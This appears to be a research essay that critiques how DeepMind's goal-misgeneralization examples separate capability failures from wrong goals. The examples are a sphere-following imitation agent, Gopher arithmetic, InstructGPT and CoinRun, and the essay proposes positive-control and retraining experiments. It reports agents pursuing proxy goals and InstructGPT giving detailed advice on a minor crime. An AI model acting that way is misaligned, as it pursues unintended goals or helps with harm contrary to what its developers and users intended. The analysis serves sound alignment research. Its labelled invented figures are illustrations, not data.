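The agent that visits coloured spheres comes from another DeepMind study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* by Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022). They wanted an agent that could learn a route by watching someone else and then remember it. The agent always gains 1 point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it gains 1 point for each sphere it enters in the correct cyclic order and loses 1 point for a wrong one, which becomes the new starting place. It can go round the cycle in either direction.

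With five spheres, two of the four choices after the first sphere are correct, then one of three, then one of two, which leaves only one sphere for the last step. A random guess at the whole order is therefore correct with probability 2/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. The network receives its most recent reward as an input, so an agent could in principle use its penalties to work out the order without a partner.

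Shah and colleagues tested the agent in worlds of 32 by 32 metres with obstacles and five spheres, running 100 episodes with each type of partner. Paired with an expert, the agent scored about as well as its partner. It also followed a bot that moved at random. With an anti-expert, which always goes to a wrong sphere next, it scored far worse than a random policy. In the original study, a scripted expert averaged 23.5 points in one flat, empty world with five spheres. An agent that made the same number of visits in a consistently wrong order would gain 1 point for the first sphere and lose about 22 for the others.

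The score with the expert is useful evidence of shared skill. Bhoopchand and colleagues used training worlds smaller than 32 metres, so the agent coped with larger spaces than it had trained in. It could cross these worlds and keep up with a partner, the two capabilities Shah and colleagues list.

By contrast, when DeepMind's researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost those capabilities and got stuck. The agent perceives its surroundings through a 14-by-14 grid of simulated laser readings in every direction, so the flip presumably made the ground appear overhead. The agent kept its capabilities with the anti-expert, so a general breakdown cannot explain that result.

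The contrast gives less evidence about the ability that the intended goal needs, which is working out the order from rewards. The flip disrupts everything the agent perceives, including the terrain, the spheres and the partner. An agent that moves well but can't work out the order would look just as competent, when partnered with an anti-expert, as an agent that can.

### Finding the order without a partner

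The original study contains direct evidence on this ability, and most of it suggests that the agent lacked it. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that the agent "cannot solve the task" when there is no bot in the world. They illustrate this with a single episode, but their measure of cultural transmission, CT, points the same way:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the expert's score. The three values of A are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. Rearranging the formula gives

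A_solo / E = (A_full + A_half) / (2E) − CT

If the agent never outscores the expert, the first term on the right is at most 1, so A_solo / E is at most 1 − CT. The researchers chose to analyse a version of the agent whose CT averaged at least 0.80 during training, so on average it earned at most about 20% of the expert's score when alone. An agent that sometimes outscored the expert could have earned a little more.

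The training method explains why. A curriculum made the worlds larger and harder whenever CT was high, so that watching the expert always earned more reward than working alone. The supplement to the later journal article, *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, confirms that under a simple version of this curriculum the agent no longer reached the stage where it solved the task independently. The researchers deliberately avoided that stage because they were interested in imitation.

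In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), an agent trained without the curriculum, in a small, flat, empty world with four spheres, first learned to follow the expert and then to remember the route. With further training, it learned to try visiting the spheres in different orders, use its rewards to identify the correct order, and repeat it more efficiently than the expert. By contrast, agents trained without any expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether and scored zero.

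This result makes the quick-tuning standard hard to apply. An agent that could already follow and remember went on to learn to experiment, while agents that started from scratch without an expert never did. Almost any learning speed is quick compared with never learning, so if the standard is read literally, the agent in the small world was capable of finding the order before it had learned how. Yet its CT was then close to 1, which means it earned almost nothing when alone.

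The curriculum-trained agent that Shah and colleagues used is a more difficult case. It faced obstacles and five spheres, where a random guess succeeds one time in 12 instead of one in three. Bhoopchand and colleagues left further training towards independence to future work, so it is unknown how quickly this agent could learn to find the order. Shah and colleagues note that the agent could in principle easily realize that it was visiting the wrong spheres, because it observes its rewards. The network receives this information but may be unable to use it. If it cannot, and tuning would be slow, then the agent's behaviour beside an anti-expert is a failure of capability by Shah and colleagues' definition.

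The agent could have avoided most of the damage more easily by standing still instead of following. This would not achieve the intended goal, but the agent would only need to respond to penalties, not work out an order. Neither study tested that response separately.

### A partner that goes wrong halfway

An experiment in the 2022 preprint avoids the problem of finding the order. The bot visited the spheres in the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent kept following it. In another episode, the bot showed the correct order for the first half and then disappeared, and the agent continued correctly from memory.

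The agent had seen the correct order by the halfway point of both episodes, so it did not have to discover it. In the second episode, it also showed that it could follow that order by itself. Its failure in the first episode is therefore much better evidence of a wrong goal than its failure beside a bot that was wrong from the start. Of the five examples, this one comes closest to showing that a system could have pursued the intended goal at the moment it pursued another.

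The evidence still comes from single episodes. The agent's memory is unlikely to have faded on its own, since in other tests the agent kept performing well for several further stretches of 900 steps after the expert had left. But watching the bot take a new route may have overwritten the agent's memory of the old one. Removing the bot shortly after it went wrong would help to settle this, because an agent that then returned to the correct order must have remembered it.

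Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a hint that the agent's network registers penalties when the agent is alone but discounts them when the expert is present. One unit in the network's memory becomes active whenever the agent enters a sphere. When the agent is alone, this response is weaker after a penalty, but penalties have no such effect when the expert is present, even if the expert's movements are noisy. This pattern in one unit over a few episodes is only suggestive, but it is consistent with an agent that has learned to rely on its partner more than on its own rewards.

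The researchers called the agent's behaviour "objective misgeneralisation" and found it unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. They suggested training it with a variety of partners, including some with different objectives, and expected it to learn whom to copy and when to explore independently. Their proposal implies that the agent still had to learn independent exploration, which fits its poor scores when alone.

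### A model that answered when it should have declined

InstructGPT is a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. In the example that Shah and colleagues reproduce, a user asks for help with a minor crime and the model gives detailed advice. GPT-3, an earlier model without this fine-tuning, responds to the same request with more questions instead of an answer.

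Shah and colleagues speculate that InstructGPT saw few harmful requests during fine-tuning. On harmless requests, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would cause harm" lead to the same behaviour, so the training could not favour the second. They call this only a possible example of goal misgeneralization because the raters, who were told to put helpfulness first, may have rewarded harmful answers. One of the people who built InstructGPT guessed, in a private exchange with Shah and colleagues, that some raters probably preferred such answers and others did not.

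DeepMind's researchers list question answering and grammar as capabilities, and InstructGPT's harmful answer plainly shows both. The intended goal also requires the model to recognize that a request is harmful and to decline it, but they measured neither ability. GPT-3's response isn't evidence of either, because it continues with more questions rather than refusing. The researchers could have tested recognition by asking InstructGPT to sort requests into harmful and harmless ones. They could also have added an instruction to decline harmful requests, to test whether changing the prompt was enough to produce a refusal.

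The table sets the capabilities that Shah and colleagues list beside the further ability that each intended goal needs.

| Example | Capabilities listed | Further ability needed | Evidence for that ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | Collecting apples, collecting shields, dodging monsters | Switching to apples once no monsters remain | No separate test. Agents trained on longer episodes do switch. |
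| Tree Gridworld | Chopping trees at a given speed | Chopping less when trees are scarce | Affinity shows it at the end of training but not at the peak of reward. |
| Arithmetic with Gopher | Querying the user, performing arithmetic | Recognizing that nothing is unknown and answering at once | Indirect, from expressions with one or three unknowns. No test with a different prompt. |
| Spheres with a partner bot | Traversing the environment, imitating another agent | Finding the correct order from reward | The original study tested the agent alone, and it failed. |
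| InstructGPT | Answering questions, grammar | Recognizing a harmful request and declining it | None |

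## Running the missing checks: positive controls and retraining

A scientist who gets a negative result usually wants a positive control, which is a sample on which the test should succeed. For example, iodine turns starch blue-black. If a student drips iodine on egg white and nothing happens, the egg white may contain no starch, or the iodine may be too old to work. The student can check the iodine by dripping some on a potato, which contains starch. The egg white result is evidence that starch is absent only if the potato darkens.

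A positive control for a game agent is a condition in which any agent with the ability should succeed, even if its usual goal lies elsewhere. Failure counts against the ability only in such a condition. CoinRun already has half of a positive control. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on varied coin positions, and it collected moved coins, which shows that the coin is visible in the small image and within reach on the changed levels. But these levels don't complete the control, because an agent that is able to get the coin but indifferent to it would still run past it.

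### Five steps for a CoinRun agent

The procedure below runs the least demanding checks first. It must distinguish blind and indifferent agents from agents that cannot steer, which detect the coin but have never learned to use the coin's position to choose a route. The table gives the expected result for each type of agent.

| Step | Blind agent | Indifferent agent | Agent unable to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
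| 1. Count deaths and stalls on the changed levels | About as many as on ordinary levels | About as many as on ordinary levels | About as many as on ordinary levels |
| 2. Block the way right and leave a coin in view | Ignores the coin | Goes to the coin if it has any attraction to it | Does not go to the coin |
| 3. Move the coin together with its usual surroundings | The coin makes no difference | Goes to the coin if it has any attraction to it | The critic may respond, but the route stays the same |
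| 4. Compare action probabilities with the coin shown and hidden | No change | No change, or a small shift towards the coin | Perhaps a change, but not towards the coin |
| 5. Retrain briefly for the coin | Learns about as slowly as an agent that has never seen a coin | Learns quickly | Learns at an intermediate speed |

An agent with no attraction to the coin would behave like one that cannot see it in steps 2, 3 and 4. Success in those steps is therefore good evidence of ability, but failure could have either cause. Of the five steps, only retraining can distinguish between the two.

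### Step 1: count deaths and stalls

Researchers should first establish that the agent still gets through the changed levels, because an agent that keeps dying will fail every later step regardless of what it detects. The same runs can show which coins the agent collects by accident. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mapped where each agent succeeded by placing the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze, keeping the walls and starting square fixed. A similar map of a CoinRun level would separate the coins on the agent's usual route from those it has to leave the route to reach. The later steps should use only coins off the route.

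Stalls can be mistaken for a loss of skill. Suppose an agent stops under a high ledge and spends the rest of the episode jumping at a coin it can't reach. It counts as stuck, but stopping there is evidence that it detects the coin and is drawn to it. Recording where each stall happens, and whether the agent also stalls there with the coin hidden, would prevent this mistake.

### Step 2: block the proxy

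The CoinRun agent's proxy is moving right, so researchers can't remove it as they could remove a star from a maze. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right. But researchers can put up a barrier too high to jump. Pressing right then gets the agent nowhere, and even a weak attraction to a coin could determine where it goes.

Armstrong and colleagues observed something close to this test when their standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. However, going back for the coin would have required a turn the agent had rarely practised. A fairer level would fork into an upper and a lower ledge, both ending at the barrier, with the coin on one of them at random. The agent could then reach the coin with moves it makes routinely.

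It may prefer one ledge regardless of the coin, so the number to measure is

effect of the coin = P(upper ledge | coin on upper) − P(upper ledge | coin on lower)

If the agent takes the upper ledge in 35% of runs when the coin is there and in 20% when the coin is on the lower ledge (both figures are invented), the coin's position has an effect of 15 percentage points, so the agent must be using it. For an agent that couldn't see the coin, the effect would be about zero, even if it strongly preferred the lower ledge.

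A score near zero is harder to interpret because the barrier itself might disrupt the network's behavior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that trained agents systematically fail simplified versions of their training games because they rely on shortcuts, such as using an opponent's position to return a ball. A level that looks easier to a person can therefore be harder for the agent. Running Shah and colleagues' coin-seeking agent on the forked levels would help, since any level that agent also fails is a bad test. Its success would be less conclusive, because its more varied training may have made it better at handling unusual levels in general.

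### Step 3: move the surroundings too

An agent may detect a coin only when the coin is beside a wall, as it always was in training. To test this, researchers could copy the end of an ordinary level, including the ground, coin and wall, onto a side platform halfway through the level. The copy should be at least 24 pixels across, because each unit in the layer that Jacob Hilton's group analysed responds to a patch of that size.

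The copy alone is not enough, since the agent might climb to the platform because of the wall. Researchers therefore need four versions of each level. The table gives invented results for the share of runs in which the agent climbs to the platform.

| | Without the coin | With the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Without the wall | 10% | 12% |
| With the wall | 30% | 60% |

With 1,000 runs per version, the standard error of each difference is about 2 points or less. The coin's 2-point effect without the wall could therefore be chance, but its 30-point effect beside a wall is too large for that. This agent would be able to find a coin and steer towards it only in familiar surroundings, so on most changed levels it would act much as if it could not see the coin. Someone who ran only the first and last versions would see a rise from 10% to 60% and wrongly credit all of it to the coin.

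Langosco and colleagues have already done part of this for the critic. Its estimates showed no significant effect of the coin, even near the end of a level, where the wall is close. So if the network responds to coins beside walls, the critic makes little use of that response. The actor might still use it, and the four versions would test whether it does.

### Step 4: compare action probabilities

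Erasing the coin from a frame and running the network again gives two sets of action probabilities. The total change is

D = ½ × Σ |π(a | coin shown) − π(a | coin hidden)|

where π(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all actions. D is 0 if the coin makes no difference and 1 if the two sets have no action in common. Several of CoinRun's 15 actions have the same effect, so researchers should add their probabilities together first. Otherwise D would count a switch between two buttons that do the same thing.

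D shows whether the agent reacts to the coin, but not whether it could use the coin's position to steer. In an invented example, the agent jumps with probability 0.25 when there is no coin, 0.33 when a coin is on a ledge above, and 0.32 when a coin is in a dip below. The agent clearly reacts, but it jumps more in both cases, so it may be treating the coin as an obstacle. An agent steering towards the coin would jump less when the coin is below.

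Any edit to the image can shift the probabilities a little, so researchers need to know how large a shift to expect from an irrelevant edit. They could erase a coin-sized piece of background from the same frames and compare the shifts. They should also choose frames at forks, where the coin is most likely to matter. If the network has a memory, as Shah and colleagues' does, the coin has to be missing from the start of the run, because otherwise the memory may still hold traces of it from earlier frames.

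### Step 5: retrain for the coin

If an agent has ignored the coin in every test so far, researchers can reward it for collecting moved coins and see how quickly it learns. An agent that can't detect the coin should take longer than one that can, because it would first have to learn to detect it.

Two well-known results resemble this test but are not examples of it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of randomly placed coins and found that 2% was enough to greatly reduce the failure. adamShimi, commenting on the 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, put the reduction at about two-thirds. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins everywhere.

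The two experiments varied the coin's position in quite different ways. In the first, 2% of the 100,000 levels, or 2,000, had a randomly placed coin. At about 20 episodes per level, the agent would have played some 40,000 episodes with such a coin. These coins could be far from the end, but the agent rarely met one. Shah and colleagues placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so "the last 20%" meant three positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%. Two-thirds of their training levels therefore had a coin short of the usual place, by at most 20% of the level's length.

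Both groups trained these agents from scratch, rewarding them throughout training for finding moved coins. The results show that the network is large enough, the images clear enough and the learning algorithm good enough to produce an agent that seeks coins. They don't show that the agent that failed already had this ability, because it didn't receive the same training.

The failed agent may already have been close to seeking coins, since so little variety is enough, but 40,000 episodes is a lot of practice. If a network can easily learn to detect coins, it is harder to tell whether an agent could already detect them or learned to during retraining.

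The amount of variety needed also differs between tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents that trained on a fixed mixture of levels kept going to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another task, the proxy was a dish that usually lay in the same place as the cheese, and about 1% was enough. An agent that goes to the dish may already know how to find an object and steer to it, so it has less to learn than one that always heads for the same corner. This is only a guess, and CoinRun doesn't fit it well, since running right requires no steering and 2% still helped a lot. The games also differ in too many other ways for us to tell from these percentages whether the guess is right.

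### Why capability failures seemed to rise

The 2021 graph also showed the agent dying or getting stuck in more episodes as the share of randomly placed coins rose. If adamShimi was right that a few randomly placed coins discourage the agent from running to the right when it can't yet do anything better, varied training would reduce its skill somewhat, at least for a while.

How the researchers sorted episodes may fully explain the rise. An agent that always runs right and misses the coin usually reaches the end, so the episode counts as a failure of objective. An agent that leaves its route for a coin takes extra risks, and if it dies on the way, that counts as a failure of capability. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for two agents on 1,000 changed levels.

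| Outcome | Agent that runs right | Agent that seeks coins |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 590 | 850 |
| Reaches the end without it | 360 | 30 |
| Dies or gets stuck | 50 | 120 |

Capability failures more than double because the second agent goes to more dangerous places and so dies more often. It may be just as good at jumping and dodging, and it collects far more coins.

The table assumes that both agents played the same changed levels. If the researchers counted capability failures on the training levels, as the 2022 paper says, the agents whose coins were placed randomly more often also faced more levels where the coin was hard to reach. That could raise their failures in the same way.

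Running all the agents on one set of ordinary levels would show whether their skill differed, because with the coin at the end they would all have to take much the same route. If the agents that trained with more random coins still died more often, they would be less skilled, perhaps because they had to learn a harder task in the same 200 million steps. If the difference in deaths disappeared, adamShimi's explanation would be unnecessary.

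### The ACE agent

Armstrong and colleagues came closer to retraining an agent after it had learned to play. After training on ordinary levels, their agent, ACE (named after their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), trained for another 100,000 steps on changed levels. There it received the coin reward that a human had picked from the algorithm's two candidates, and never the game's own reward.

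ACE trained further for only 100,000 steps, or around 1,000 episodes at about 100 steps each, whereas the standard CoinRun agent had trained for 200 million steps. After this further training, ACE collected 71.70% of moved coins, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent.

The paper calls this a "more than four-fold improvement", counting only the coins beyond the 55.50% that a random policy collects. ACE exceeded that baseline by 16.20 percentage points and the standard agent by 3.63. In total, ACE collected about 21% more coins than the standard agent. Its net gain of 12.57 points equals just under a third of the 40.87% of coins that the standard agent missed.

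A gain this large after so little training suggests that the agent already had most of what it needed, but its ability to detect moved coins may have been new. The algorithm had to tell coins from walls to build its two reward functions, and it could have done this even if the network that chose the actions could not detect moved coins. That network may then have learned to detect them from the new reward during the 100,000 steps.

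Armstrong and colleagues also don't report how many moved coins ACE collected before its extra training, so the comparison has no proper baseline. The standard agent is a poor substitute because it receives different inputs from ACE. The researchers also didn't train a fresh network on the same reward and measure how long it took to catch up. ACE's result shows that an agent can improve at collecting moved coins without the game's reward, but it is only weak evidence about what the standard agent could already do.

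### Comparing the failed agent with other networks

A proper test of DeepMind's quick-tuning standard needs at least the failed agent, a fresh network with the same design, and a network that can run, jump and dodge but has never seen a coin. Researchers could train this third network on ordinary levels with the coin invisible.

Researchers should then retrain a second copy of the failed agent with its visual layers frozen, so that the weights of the shared image-processing network stay fixed while the actor and critic continue to learn. This copy can't build a new coin detector in the frozen layers, so it has to use the information they already pass on. Even layers that have never trained on coins pass on some information about them, so researchers should also retrain a copy of the coinless runner with its visual layers frozen.

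All five networks should train on the same levels, with every coin off the usual route. If researchers placed the coins at random, the failed agent would collect well over half of them just by running right, and the reward would strengthen that habit. Some coins should be only a short jump from the route, so that every agent that can move finds a few by chance and can learn from them. Episodes should also end after about 200 steps. Otherwise, an agent that reaches the end wall without the coin could spend hundreds of steps there, and agents trained for the same number of episodes could have had very different amounts of practice.

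The score is the number of episodes a network needs before it can collect 70% of the coins on 1,000 new levels. All the numbers in the table are invented, and "never" means not within 400,000 episodes.

| Network | If the failed agent was indifferent | If it was unable to steer | If it was blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed agent | 5,000 | 25,000 | 55,000 |
| Failed agent, visual layers frozen | 6,000 | 30,000 | Never |
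| Coinless runner | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Coinless runner, visual layers frozen | Never | Never | Never |
| Fresh network | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The failed agent learns 80 times as fast as the fresh network if it was indifferent, 16 times as fast if it was unable to steer, and about 7 times as fast if it was blind. All of these could pass for quick tuning, so a researcher who compared the agent only with the fresh network might conclude that a blind agent could find coins. The indifferent agent still learns 12 times as fast as the coinless runner, but the blind one learns only 1.09 times as fast.

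The frozen copies help distinguish the agent that cannot steer from the blind one. The visual layers of the agent that cannot steer already carry the coin's position, so its actor can learn to use it. The blind agent's frozen layers pass on nothing useful about the coin, so that copy never reaches 70%. If the frozen coinless runner reached 70%, the frozen test would be useless, because layers with no training on coins would evidently pass on enough information.

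Learning speed varies a lot from run to run, so each network needs several random seeds. Suppose the natural logarithm of the number of episodes has a standard deviation of 0.5 between seeds. With ten seeds per network, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

0.5 × √(2/10) = 0.22

On a log scale, a ratio of 12 is a difference of ln 12 = 2.48, or about 11 standard errors, while a ratio of 1.09 is a difference of 0.09, or less than half a standard error. If the real numbers were similar, ten seeds would be plenty to tell an indifferent agent from a blind one.

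### When retraining is slow for another reason

An agent might also learn slowly because of what it learned before. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* describes 96 maze agents that trained for 3 million steps to reach one object, then another 3 million to reach a second. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, such as its shape. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, but they valued the new feature much less than they would have without the overlap.

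The study models this effect by giving each feature a value and treating an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values until the sum reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43 using the researchers' estimate of 0.698 for the constant τ. If every feature starts at zero and is equally easy to learn, which was not quite true of the real agents, training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.72 each. If the agent has already trained on a red ring, red starts at 0.72, so the red cross is only 0.72 short of the target. Red and cross share that increase, and cross ends up with 0.36, half of what it would have had. The agent learns less about the cross because red already accounts for part of the reward.

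The end wall could slow learning about the coin in the same way, even in an agent that sees coins perfectly well. If most retraining levels had the coin in its usual place by the wall, the agent would already expect a reward there and would gain little from learning about the coin. That is another reason to keep every retraining coin away from the wall. Even then, the old habit of running right may take time to fade. The maze agents' second stage lasted as long as their first, so the study doesn't show how much delay to expect in brief retraining.

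Researchers could measure the delay with a positive control for retraining: an agent known to detect moved coins but ignore them. They could train it with a reward for reaching the right-hand end and scatter coins that earn nothing. They could also train an extra output of its visual layers to report where the coins are. Accurate reports would prove that those layers carry the coins' locations. If this agent needed 5,000 episodes of retraining to start collecting coins and the failed agent needed 55,000, the failed agent was probably unable to detect the coins. If both needed about 55,000, the failed agent's slow learning would not be evidence that it couldn't detect them.

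### When retraining is fast for another reason

Brief training can also improve an agent's score by fixing something unrelated to the ability being tested. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games for agents built on language models, researchers fine-tuned models on records of play. The models' scores improved, largely because they learned to produce valid actions more reliably. Before fine-tuning, some of the models had often failed to do anything meaningful in the games, so their low scores were poor evidence of how well they understood a game. The higher scores after fine-tuning don't prove that they understood it all along.

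A CoinRun agent always chooses a valid action, but after retraining it could still collect more coins without having learned to go to them. It might survive longer on the new levels, or it might jump more often everywhere and hit more coins by accident. Researchers can check for both by repeating the earlier steps on the retrained agent. They can count deaths to see whether its coin total rose only because it died less often. They can also hide the coin, in which case an agent that only jumps more would still collect nearly as many. Only an agent that has learned to go to coins should lose most of its gain.
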